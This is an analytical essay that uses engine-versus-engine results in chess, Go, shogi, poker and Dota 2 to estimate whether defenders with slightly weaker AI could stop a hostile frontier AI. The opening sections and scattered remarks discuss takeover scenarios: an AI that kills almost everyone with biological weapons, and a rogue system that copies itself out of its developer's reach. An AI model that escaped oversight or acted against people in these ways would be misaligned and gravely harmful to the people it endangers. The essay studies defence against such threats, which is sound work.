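# Win rates between unequal game engines as a model of conflict among AI systems

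## What is the comparison, and how is a gap in strength measured?

An engine is a computer program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Engines play each other in public tournaments and in their developers' own tests, which has produced a large record of games between stronger and weaker artificial players. That record may bear on a question about AI risk. Suppose an AI system acts against people's interests, on its own or because someone misuses it, and the people trying to stop it have somewhat weaker AI of their own. Would the stronger system necessarily win?

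The frontier system is the most capable AI system that exists at a given time. The defenders are the people and institutions, together with their AI, who try to stop a hostile or misused system. Their lag is how many months their AI trails the frontier system. In the worst case for the defenders, the hostile system is the frontier system, and the question is how large their lag can be while they can still stop it.

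Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the contest in much the same way in *My response to AI 2027*. He was answering a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In one of its endings, the leading AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, lamps and sensors into buildings by then. He also thought a person facing a superhuman persuader should have a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" on their side. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, feared that well-intentioned AIs six months behind would lose.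 They disagree partly about how much being slightly less capable lowers an AI's chance of winning, which engine results can at least measure for games.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman had made a related argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argued that people will use every tool they have, including many AI tools, unlike the human player in a chess match, so the relevant contest is between people assisted by AI and an AI that pursues its own long-term plans. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. They are optimistic mainly because they think the world is too chaotic for very long plans to work, and lag plays little part in their reasoning. In their view, extra intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns in strategy, even where it brings large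 returns in engineering. If they are right, a big gap in general ability could translate into only a small gap in strategic ability.

Most chess analogies in this debate concern a different match, between a person and a far better player. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal recounts how Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of the fight, since the amateur should expect to lose. titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, put the nominal chance of beating the chess engine Stockfish at 1 in 1.3 million, then beat it repeatedly in games where Stockfish started without its queen. The post also suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI they can control might defeat a much more intelligent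 rogue one. The games tested how much extra material makes up for a huge gap in skill, but they did not test that suggestion, because no weaker engine took part. Two engines of nearly equal strength, starting with the same pieces, resemble the defenders' situation more closely.

### Engines, tournaments and ladders

A chess engine typically works by searching through possible continuations from the current position. It estimates how good the resulting positions are for each side and picks the move that leads to the best one it can force. Stockfish, free software developed by volunteers, was the strongest chess engine that runs on ordinary processors in November 2026. Leela Chess Zero, a frequent rival, uses a large neural network and runs on graphics chips. Both play far better than any human.

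In an engine tournament, organisers run programs by different teams against each other under fixed conditions. The best known for chess is the Top Chess Engine Championship, which began in 2010. The organisers choose the openings, so not every game starts from the normal position, and in recent seasons the two best engines have met in a final of 100 games. That may be too few to show which engine is stronger, since telling two closely matched engines apart with confidence can take thousands of games. Separate rating lists partly meet this need, as their testers run many more games under their own conditions.

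A self-play ladder rates versions of one system, trained with different amounts of compute (calculation) or for different lengths of time, by playing them against each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, built a large one for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a method by which a neural network learns a game entirely by playing itself, to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved about 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Agents then played each other 1,024 times per pairing, half of the games with each colour, for about 700 million games in all.

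Tournaments and ladders correspond to different versions of the defenders' problem. If the defenders rely on a rival company's AI, it is like a tournament's runner-up, because a different team built it, perhaps with different strengths, and nobody set the size of the gap in advance. If they rely on last year's model from the same developer, it is like a lower rung on a ladder. Ladders have a great advantage as evidence because the experimenter knows how much more training the stronger version had, while a tournament table shows only who won.

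### From a rating gap to an expected score

Both kinds of contest usually report strength as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, the physics professor and chess master who devised the system for human players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game that the player should get against a given opponent. In the version of the system now standard for engines, it depends only on d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

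expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 0 the formula gives one half. With d = 100 it gives 0.64, so the stronger player should collect 64 points from 100 games and the weaker one 36.

There is an equivalent form that is often easier to think with. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set it out before using it to study AlphaZero agents. Each player has a positive number called strength, and the players share the points in proportion to their strengths:

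expected score of A = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The rating is strength on a logarithmic scale, rating = 400 × log10(strength). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives 1 / (1 + strength of B / strength of A). Because strength is 10^(rating/400), the ratio of B's strength to A's is 10^(−d/400), and substituting this gives the first formula.

A 400-point lead means ten times the strength, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times the strength. Adding rating gaps multiplies the strength ratios. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C, A has √10 × √10 = 10 times C's strength and should score 91% against C.

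The ratio form is useful here because strength can be expressed in terms of another quantity, such as computing power. If strength rises predictably with computing power, a lead in computing power can be converted directly into an expected score.

### Expected score and win rate

The win rate is the share of games that a player wins. It is lower than the expected score whenever draws occur, and the Elo formula does not include the draw rate.

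In an invented example, engine A is rated 100 points above engine B and scores 64 points in a match of 100 games, as the formula predicts. Since a draw counts as half a point, A could get that score with 64 wins, 36 losses and no draws, or with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The rating gap is the same in both cases, but B loses 64 games in the first and only 28 in the second, where it wins none.

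The drawn match is worse for a player who wants to win, but twice as good for one who only wants to avoid losing, because B gets through 72 games without losing instead of 36. If the stronger side's expected score is E (at least one half), the weaker side's is 1 − E. The weaker side's chance of avoiding a loss is smallest, at 1 − E, when there are no draws. It is largest, at 2 × (1 − E), when the weaker side never wins and takes all its points from draws, because a draw is worth half a point. A rating gap therefore fixes the chance of not losing to within a factor of two, and the draw rate determines where in that range it falls.

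| Rating gap | Strength ratio | Stronger side's expected score | Stronger side's win rate | Weaker side's chance of not losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 57% | 14–57% | 43–86% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% | 28–64% | 36–72% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% | 52–76% | 24–48% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% | 82–91% | 9–18% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% | 98–99% | 1–2% |

A slightly weaker player can draw most games, but a player who is 400 points behind cannot, because their expected score is too low to include that many half-points. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish more than 800 points above the highest rating ever reached by Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human player, which gives nominal odds of about 100 to 1. A footnote adds that the one point Carlsen could expect from about 100 games would almost certainly come from two draws. Similarly, titotal's 1 in 1.3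 million is an expected score, and the chance of an outright win could be lower.

This matters because defenders may not need to win. A hospital network that keeps running through an attack has succeeded, even if nobody finds and shuts down the attacker. Vitalik argues similarly that defence against biological attacks need not be a clean victory, because a high probability that an attack at least partly fails could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has something to lose. On that view, the last column is the relevant one. But a draw may not always favour the defenders. A rogue system that has copied itself out of its developer's reach may also be content with a stalemate, and then the defenders have to force a win.

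### One pool, one set of conditions

A rating describes results within one pool of players. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in the pool would not change any predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Jones could set zero at perfect play only because a program already existed that plays Hex perfectly on small boards. Chess has no comparable reference point. Human players and engines are also rated in separate pools, and too few serious games connect the two to calibrate one against the other, so subtracting Carlsen's rating from Stockfish's gives only a rough idea of the gap.

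Ratings also depend on the test conditions. Stockfish had a rating of about 3650 on one of the main rating lists in November 2026, in games where each side has 15 minutes for 40 moves. Different hardware, more time, other openings or another set of opponents could change both that rating and the gaps between Stockfish and other engines. An engine that depends on graphics chips may drop several places when testers run it only on ordinary processors.

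The formula also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C by the sum of the two gaps. Estimates of large gaps depend heavily on this assumption. At 800 points the weaker player should score about one point in a hundred games, so testers learn little from direct play and mostly infer the gap from games against opponents in between. Jones calls transitivity the central limitation of the system and gives rock-paper-scissors as the case where it fails completely. Suppose one program always beats a second, the second always beats a third, and the third always beats the first. If they all play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating, and the formula predicts an even score in games whose result is certain. A milder failure could occur among AI systems in a conflict. One might be better at breaking into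 computers and another at spotting manipulation, so which was stronger, and by how much, would depend on the kind of attack.

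## How often does the better of two top chess engines win?

In each final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) since 2018, the better engine has won between 10 and 41 of the 100 games. The runner-up avoided losing the other 59 to 90, mostly by drawing. Part of that range comes from differences in strength, but much of it comes from the starting positions the organisers assigned, which have become less balanced over the years.

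### The 100-game final

The finalists come from the championship's top division. In the Season 21 final, each engine had 120 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, according to *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal* on the chess site Lichess. The bonus has been 12 seconds per move in recent seasons. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), on the blog My TCEC Experience, reports that the average game lasted 82 moves and more than four hours. In *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*, Chessdom, the website that organises the championship, described the computers used as "levels above any other setup available publicly".

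In Season 27, Jeroen Noomen chose the first moves of each game, and the engines played the rest. They play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game, and the two games form a game pair.

The table shows the results of selected finals, taken from the championship's records. Chessdom lists these records for every final that Stockfish won. The Elo gap is calculated from the winner's score using the expected-score formula.

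| Season | Winner and runner-up | Winner's wins, draws, losses | Score | Elo gap | Games the runner-up did not lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (2018) | Stockfish, Houdini | 20, 78, 2 | 59 | 63 | 80 |
| 12 (2018) | Stockfish, Komodo | 29, 62, 9 | 60 | 70 | 71 |
| 14 (2018–19) | Stockfish, Leela | 10, 81, 9 | 50.5 | 3 | 90 |
| 15 (2019) | Leela, Stockfish | 14, 79, 7 | 53.5 | 24 | 86 |
| 17 (2020) | Leela, Stockfish | 17, 71, 12 | 52.5 | 17 | 83 |
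| 20 (2020–21) | Stockfish, Leela | 14, 78, 8 | 53 | 21 | 86 |
| 22 (2022) | Stockfish, KomodoDragon | 28, 63, 9 | 59.5 | 67 | 72 |
| 25 (2023) | Stockfish, Leela | 27, 50, 23 | 52 | 14 | 73 |
| 27 (2024–25) | Stockfish, Leela | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5 | 60 | 65 |
| 28 (2025) | Stockfish, Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5 | 53 | 64 |
| 29 (2026) | Stockfish, Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 59 | 63 | 59 |

Stockfish has won every final since Season 18, so the winner of the match is much easier to predict than the winner of a game. Short matches are less reliable, and eight games are too few to show a lead of 60 points. Before the Season 29 final, Stockfish beat Reckless 4.5–3.5 over eight games in the top division, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Uski (2026) pointed out on a computer chess forum, in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, that Leela had scored 50% against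 Stockfish in the same division.

The Season 29 final was still the main league's most recent in November 2026. That month Stockfish also beat Leela in the final of the championship's knockout cup, with 5 wins, 15 draws and 4 losses. The cup games were much faster, with 30 minutes per engine plus 3 seconds a move.

### The same score from very different games

Stockfish scored 59 out of 100 against both Houdini in 2018 and Reckless in 2026, which implies a lead of about 63 Elo in each match. However, Houdini won only 2 games against Stockfish, while Reckless won 23.

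Reckless also lost 41 games, while Houdini lost 20, so Houdini's result was better for a side that only needs to survive. A runner-up that scores 41 out of 100 avoids losing in between 41% of games (if it draws none) and 82% (if it wins none). Houdini avoided losing in 80% of its games and Reckless in 59%.

These two matches give noticeably different answers about whether slightly weaker defenders can hold out. One suggests that the stronger side wins one time in five, and the other suggests two times in five. Choosing between the figures requires knowing why the draws disappeared.

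### Draws and biased openings

A chess player can make small errors, stand slightly worse for a whole game and still draw. The draw margin is how much advantage a side can concede before it loses. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, gives a rough measure of this margin. The developers scale the engine's evaluation so that an advantage of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself. Even at 1.00, the worse side avoids losing about half the time, nearly always by drawing. White's edge in the normal starting position is far smaller, and two strong engines will usually stay inside the margin.

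A match of 100 draws does not show tournament organisers which engine is better. The African Chess Confederation, reporting on Season 23, explained that engines had improved so much that organisers needed heavily biased openings to separate them. A biased opening gives one side a comfortable advantage, and the engines take turns playing that side. If the bias is too large, the opening is "busted" and each engine wins when it has the better side.

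The ideal biased opening is close to the boundary between a draw and a win, where a small difference in skill can change the result. Stockfish's testers have used one set of openings whose file name includes the range +0.90 to +1.19. If those numbers are on a similar scale to Stockfish's own evaluations, the favoured side wins about half the time from these positions.

Draws in the final fell from about 80 in 2018 to 36 in 2026 because the organisers used biased openings, not because the engines made more mistakes. These openings give one side most of the advantage it needs to win before the engines make a move.

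Unbalanced openings also change what a win means. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, matched Stockfish 19 against nine other engines, most of them other versions of Stockfish, for 3,000 games each from openings that favour White. White won 9,835 of the 27,000 games and Black won 40, so even the stronger engine almost never won from the worse side.

Stockfish 16 was the weakest engine in that test, about 93 Elo behind Stockfish 19. It scored 36.9% and drew 58.4% of its games, so it won 7.7% and lost 33.9%. Black hardly ever won, so these figures can be split by colour. With White, Stockfish 16 won roughly 15% of its games and lost at most 3%. With Black, it lost about two-thirds, compared with a little over a third for the side with Black when the engines were nearly equal in strength.

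I'd put more weight on this than on the overall score when thinking about defenders.

The weaker engine almost never lost when it had the better position, but usually lost when it had the worse one. If a conflict resembles a biased opening, a starting advantage could matter more than a 90-point rating deficit.

### Why game pairs are the better unit

When each engine wins the same opening from the favoured side, the two wins cancel out and don't show which engine is better. Counting results by pairs of games removes these wins. An engine wins a pair if it scores more than one point from the two games.

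In the Season 28 final, Leela won about one game in five against Stockfish but only one pair in ten. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) follows the lead through the match, and from its account Stockfish won 19 pairs, Leela won 5 and 26 were level. Leela won 21 games, but 16 of those wins came in openings that Stockfish also won with colours reversed, so those pairs were level.

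One of Stockfish's 19 pairs had little to do with chess strength. Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug in its clock management. Stockfish also won the other game, making this the only pair in which one engine won both.

Season 22 is more extreme. KomodoDragon won 9 games, but Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points* reports that Stockfish did not lose a single opening over the two games played from it. Each time Stockfish lost a game, it won the other game from the same opening. KomodoDragon still tied at least 31 of the 50 pairs.

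Season 29 probably followed the same pattern. Unless one engine won both games of some pair, Stockfish's record of 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses means that Reckless won at most 9 pairs. At least 14 of Reckless's 23 wins would then have come in openings that Stockfish also won. Most of the apparent difference between how well Reckless and Houdini can beat Stockfish therefore comes from the openings.

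Larger samples give similar results. Pohl counted 60,000 game pairs in a test of leading engines, and 38.9% of them ended level. Half of the level pairs were two draws, and in the other half each engine won once. NCM, a site that tests new builds of Stockfish, played a September 2025 build against the older Stockfish 15 for 20,000 games from biased openings. Stockfish 15 was 106 Elo weaker and won 11% of the games but only 3% of the pairs. Another 35% of the pairs ended level, and it lost the other 62%.

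Analyzing the games in pairs also gives a more precise estimate. If the 100 games of Season 28 had been independent, luck could easily have moved the score by 7 points in either direction. Using pairs reduces this to about 5 points, because much of the variation came from the openings and cancels within each pair. Stockfish's true lead could still have been anywhere from about 20 to 85 Elo, so the gaps in the table of finals are rough estimates.

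### The same two engines from different openings

Pairs solve the problem of meaningless wins, but the openings still matter to a side that only needs to hold out. *Useful data* has the cleanest evidence. The Stockfish developers played version 17 against version 14 from both ordinary and biased openings, at two speeds, with 35,840 pairs in each condition. The table shows the weaker engine's results.

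| Openings | Starting time per engine | Elo gap | Pairs won | Pairs level | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 seconds | 108 | 1.7% | 45% | 53% |
| Ordinary | 60 seconds | 72 | 0.4% | 62% | 38% |
| Biased | 10 seconds | 165 | 1.2% | 18% | 81% |
| Biased | 60 seconds | 164 | 0.5% | 15% | 85% |

In the 60-second games, switching from ordinary to biased openings more than doubled the Elo gap between the same two engines. The weaker engine tied 62% of game pairs from ordinary openings but only 15% from biased ones.

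The ratio of pairs won to pairs lost is much more stable. The developers use it to define a measure they call normalized game pair Elo:

normalized game pair Elo = 100 × log10((2 × D + W) / (2 × T + L))

Here W is the number of pairs the stronger engine won by 1.5–0.5 and D the number it won 2–0, while L and T are the same counts for the weaker engine. Level pairs drop out. For the 60-second games the measure is 205 from ordinary openings and 221 from biased ones, so it is nearly independent of the openings. (Its points are on a different scale from ordinary Elo.)

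That makes it useful for comparing engines, but it doesn't predict well whether the weaker one will survive, because it ignores the level pairs that a defender would care about.

It also casts doubt on the idea that Houdini and Reckless were equally far behind Stockfish. Biased openings widen the Elo gap between two engines, so a 63-point gap from the milder openings of 2018 probably reflects a larger difference in strength than the same gap from the openings of 2026. The game pairs also suggest that Houdini was further behind, since it won only two games and so can have won at most two of the 50 pairs.

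### What happens from balanced positions

The best-known match without biased openings was between AlphaZero and Stockfish 8. In *Science* in 2018, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported 1,000 games, of which AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of 57.45%, or a lead of 52 Elo.

Stockfish's score against Leela in Season 28 was almost exactly the same as AlphaZero's against Stockfish 8. Leela won 21% of its games and won or drew 64%, while Stockfish 8 won 0.6% and won or drew 84.5%. In an earlier 100-game match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, the same split as in the hypothetical draw-heavy match used above to explain expected scores.

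Stockfish is now far stronger than the version AlphaZero beat, though people still cite AlphaZero as the engine that crushed it. *Useful data* also reports a tournament between Stockfish releases in which version 15 finished about 470 to 560 Elo above version 8, depending on the openings. The numbers are not directly comparable with AlphaZero's, because those games lasted seconds, while AlphaZero's lasted hours and used different hardware. Still, AlphaZero's 52-point lead over version 8 is small next to that gain, and Stockfish had reached version 19 by September 2026.

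Extra thinking time for both sides makes balanced games even harder to win. In the matches between Stockfish 17 and 14, six times as much time raised the share of level pairs from 45% to 62% with ordinary openings. It also made the weaker engine's wins, already rare, even less frequent. With biased openings, the extra time slightly helped the stronger engine, presumably because it became better at converting an existing advantage.

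In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may consult engines, and the large majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. With that much time, a somewhat weaker engine probably makes few errors large enough to turn a draw into a loss, so having the best engine is less of an advantage, at least against an opponent who is content to draw.

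### When draws stop saving the weaker engine

The draw margin no longer protects a weaker engine when the gap in strength is large enough. NCM (2020) played a Stockfish build from January 2013 against Stockfish 7 for 20,000 games from ordinary openings. The old build, which was 286 Elo weaker, won 340 games, drew 5,791 and lost 13,869, more than two-thirds of the total.

The next table compares this gap with smaller ones. One row comes from a match in *Useful data* between two copies of the same Stockfish version, one running on a single processor thread and the other on eight. The last column gives the highest chance of not losing that is consistent with the score.

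| Weaker and stronger side | Openings | Elo gap | Weaker side won | Drew | Lost | Did not lose | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, AlphaZero | Ordinary | 52 | 0.6% | 83.9% | 15.5% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| One thread, eight threads | Ordinary | 179 | 0.3% | 52.1% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 52.7% |
| 2013 build, Stockfish 7 | Ordinary | 286 | 1.7% | 29.0% | 69.3% | 30.7% | 32.4% |
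| Stockfish 16, Stockfish 19 | Biased | 93 | 7.7% | 58.4% | 33.9% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Stockfish 15, 2025 build | Biased | 106 | 11.3% | 47.8% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 70.4% |

From ordinary openings, the weaker engine hardly ever wins, so nearly all its points come from draws, which count half a point each. Its chance of not losing is therefore about twice its expected score, and within two percentage points of that figure in every case. By this rule, the weaker engine starts to lose more than half its games when the gap passes roughly 190 Elo.

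When the openings are biased, the rule gives only an upper limit, and the weaker engine falls further short of it. Counting by pairs of games makes the decline look even steeper. Stockfish 14 lost 85% of its pairs against Stockfish 17 from biased openings, although it was only 72 Elo weaker from ordinary openings at the same speed.

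## What is a lead worth in games where draws are rare or luck matters?

The weaker of two top chess engines scores mostly by drawing. Go and the team video game Dota 2 have no draws, and the Japanese board game shogi has very few, so almost all of the weaker side's points have to come from wins. In Go, a program with a modest lead in strength wins about 60% of games, and one with a large lead wins nearly all of them. In poker, the cards decide most single hands, so the better program's lead shows only over a very long match.

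### Go, where half a point decides

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. White moves second and gets extra points, called komi, as compensation. Komi is usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by a large margin.

The best-known results between Go programs come from DeepMind's AlphaGo series. AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, followed later that year. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated all three in a tournament with five seconds per move. The ratings were 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

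The gap of 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87 from 100 games. When the two played 100 games with two hours each, AlphaGo Zero won 89 and lost 11. That is as close as anyone could expect from 100 games, even though the ratings came from much faster play. (The paper prints the Elo formula with *e* where the standard version has 10, which would predict only 69. But it also equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning, which fits the standard version.)

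AlphaGo Master lost about eight games in nine to AlphaGo Zero, even though the two programs were closely related. They used the same learning algorithm and network design, but Master started from human games and kept some handwritten features. A chess engine with the same 11% score could have drawn as many as 22 games in 100, since each draw counts as half a point.

AlphaGo Lee lost all 100 of its games against AlphaGo Zero, although it ran on 48 of Google's AI chips and its opponent ran on four. The version of AlphaGo Zero that won these games had trained for only three days. The published rating of 5,185 belongs to a version with a larger network that trained for about 40 days. That version is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee and would be expected to lose about one game in 4,100, but this gap doesn't describe the programs that played the match. A program with a lead of 600 Elo would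 win 100 games in a row about one time in 20, so the winner's lead was probably above 600, but the score can't show how far above.

Very high ratings also need some caution. Silver and colleagues included results against human players when they calculated the rating scale, because they thought AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high. Programs that mostly play related programs can build up large rating gaps that might not hold against other opponents.

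Newer Go results include much smaller steps. KataGo, a strong free engine that volunteers help to train, has ranked 958 of its networks by playing them against each other in about 2.1 million games. In 2020 its developers guessed that a new set of networks was about 40 Elo stronger than the previous set, enough to win about 56 games in 100 against it.

Direct matches between successive KataGo networks are harder to find. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, the user Vargo matched a network with the 18-block design that KataGo introduced in 2023 against an older 60-block network, on a small 9×9 board with one second per move. The newer network won 27–19, which is 59% or a lead of about 60 Elo, but 46 games are too few to rule out equal strength.

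A better training method can also produce an engine that wins every game, without any extra training. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its own method, KLENT, with AlphaZero on the full 19×19 Go board, using the same amount of simulated play for each. KLENT won all the evaluation games. In a contest like Go, defenders who matched a rival's computing power could still lose badly if the rival had found a better way to use it.

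### One program in three games

AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero, is useful here because it played chess, shogi and Go with almost the same design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports 100 games of each, with a minute per move. AlphaZero's shogi opponent was Elmo, that year's computer world champion. The Elo leads below are calculated from the scores.

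| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drew | Lost | Elo lead | Games the opponent did not lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 | 72 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 402 | 10 |

AlphaZero had a smaller lead in Go than in chess, yet its Go opponent lost more than twice as many games as Stockfish, its chess opponent. The Go opponent also won 40 games, while Stockfish won none. A defender would therefore much rather play chess if it only has to survive, but would choose Go if it has to beat the attacker outright.

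In chess, AlphaZero's lead in skill often produced only a draw, especially when it played Black. It won 25 of its 50 games with White, who moves first, but only 3 of 50 with Black. Its lead was enough to turn White's small initial edge into a win half the time, but almost never enough to win when the opponent had that edge. In shogi, AlphaZero won 43 and 47 games with the two colours, so the side it played hardly mattered.

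Shogi falls between chess and Go because draws are possible but rare. A player who captures a piece can later put it back on the board as their own. Trades in chess gradually remove the material that either side would need to win, but traded shogi pieces can return as new attackers, so a player who falls behind usually can't reach a draw by trading pieces off.

Still, the rules can't explain all of Elmo's defeat. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes AlphaZero's lead as larger in shogi than in chess, and Elmo was probably easier to beat than Stockfish. AlphaZero passed Elmo after less than two hours of training, compared with four hours for Stockfish. Shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions, whereas chess programs had done so two decades earlier and had kept improving since.

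Frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess compared with shogi or Go, as Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote. Draws keep the score near 50% even when one side is clearly better. KataGo estimates that doubling an engine's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo in Go, enough to win 70–81% of games. In the chess match between one and eight processor threads described above, three doublings of the thread count were worth only 179 Elo in total. These are different engines, and eight threads don't give a full eightfold speedup, but the difference is large.

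So draws probably help a weaker chess engine twice, by shrinking the Elo gap as well as by saving games at any given gap.

### Poker, where one hand shows very little

Most research on two-player poker uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In each hand, the players get two private cards each, share up to five public cards and bet chips on who has the better combination. One player wins the chips at stake. A match consists of many hands, and the aim is to win as many chips as possible over all of them (*OpenHoldem*, 2020).

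The share of hands won is a poor measure of skill. Suppose a program plays 100 hands, losing one chip in each of 60 and winning two chips in each of the other 40. It has lost most of the hands but is 20 chips ahead. Good players do something like this when they give up weak cards for a small loss and win more with strong ones.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets, and the smaller is half its size. The players alternate between them, so a player who always folds immediately loses an average of 750 per hand. According to *DeepStack* (2017), a professional should aim to win at least 50.

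In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) matched their poker program ReBeL against two earlier ones. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 thousandths of a big blind per hand, plus or minus 5, and BabyTartanian8 by 9, plus or minus 4. The lead over Slumbot is close to a professional's target, but it is small compared with the many big blinds a player can easily win or lose in a single hand.

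*Search in Imperfect Information Games* covers the program Claudico's match against four professional poker players, which gives an idea of how much luck poker involves.

Claudico lost by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 80,000 hands, and even that result was on the edge of statistical significance, according to the 2021 thesis. A later match in January 2017 lasted 120,000 hands, which was long enough to be conclusive.

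If 90 was only just significant after 80,000 hands, the standard error was about 46. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so results must have varied by about 13 big blinds per hand (46 × √80,000, in thousandths). With that spread, the chance of finishing ahead is approximately

chance of winning the match = Φ(m × √n / 13,000)

where m is the lead in thousandths of a big blind per hand, n is the number of hands and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to ReBeL's two leads. It is a rough estimate, since the spread depends on how the players bet.

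| Hands in the match | ReBeL's chance of beating Slumbot (lead of 45) | ReBeL's chance of beating BabyTartanian8 (lead of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

The match between ReBeL and Slumbot is still close to a coin flip after 1,000 hands, but Slumbot has almost no chance of winning over a million. A lead one-fifth the size needs 25 times as many hands to give the same confidence.

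Luck protects a weaker player much less when the opponent has found a specific weakness. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports tests of the 2016 version of Slumbot against local best response, a method that uses knowledge of how a program plays to find profitable replies. Slumbot lost between 522 and 4,020 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets the method could use. In three of the four tests, it would have lost less by folding every hand. An ordinary match against a somewhat better program would not have revealed a weakness of that size.

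### Dota 2, where small gains build on each other

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each team sees only the area around its own units, so it has to guess what the opponent is doing, as in poker. But a game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent chose about 20,000 actions in that time. With so many decisions, one unlucky guess probably matters much less than one unlucky hand in poker.

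OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2 from June 2018 to April 2019. It beat the world champions 2–0 that April and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, a lead of more than 676 Elo.

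Rerun needed only about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, the team kept changing the code and the network, and the game's publisher kept changing the game. Restarting each time would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the trained network into the new setup more than twenty times, a process they called surgery. Rerun trained on the final setup throughout and finished 51 days after OpenAI Five.

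Berner and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five, which they had trained with surgery, levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which they had trained from scratch. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from surgery and how much from the months OpenAI Five spent on older versions of the game. They stopped training Rerun once its win rate had passed 98%, but they expected it to keep improving, so 98% is not an upper limit.

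Dota's rules help explain why a lead in skill produces such lopsided results. Players collect gold and use it to make their heroes stronger, so a team that wins an early fight has an advantage in the next one. A slightly worse team may therefore face a stronger opponent every minute, unlike a slightly worse chess engine, which can defend the same position for hours. Early versions of OpenAI Five often won in under 20 minutes when they got ahead, but couldn't recover when they fell behind.

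### Which game would a conflict resemble?

The final table compares the games. Its chess figures come from Schröder's *Leela the forgotten engine*, which reports 3,000 games between a recent version of Leela and Stockfish 17.1. Leela won 614, drew 2,121 and lost 265.

| Game and match | Chance of a draw | Role of luck | Size of the lead | Better side's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Leela and Stockfish 17.1 | 71% | None in the rules | 40 Elo | 20% |
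| Shogi: AlphaZero and Elmo | 2% | None in the rules | 402 Elo | 90% |
| Go: AlphaZero and 3-day AlphaGo Zero | None | None in the rules | 70 Elo | 60% |
| Go: AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master | None | None in the rules | 363 Elo | 89% |
| Dota 2: Rerun and OpenAI Five | None | Some, spread over a long game | At least 676 Elo | Over 98% |
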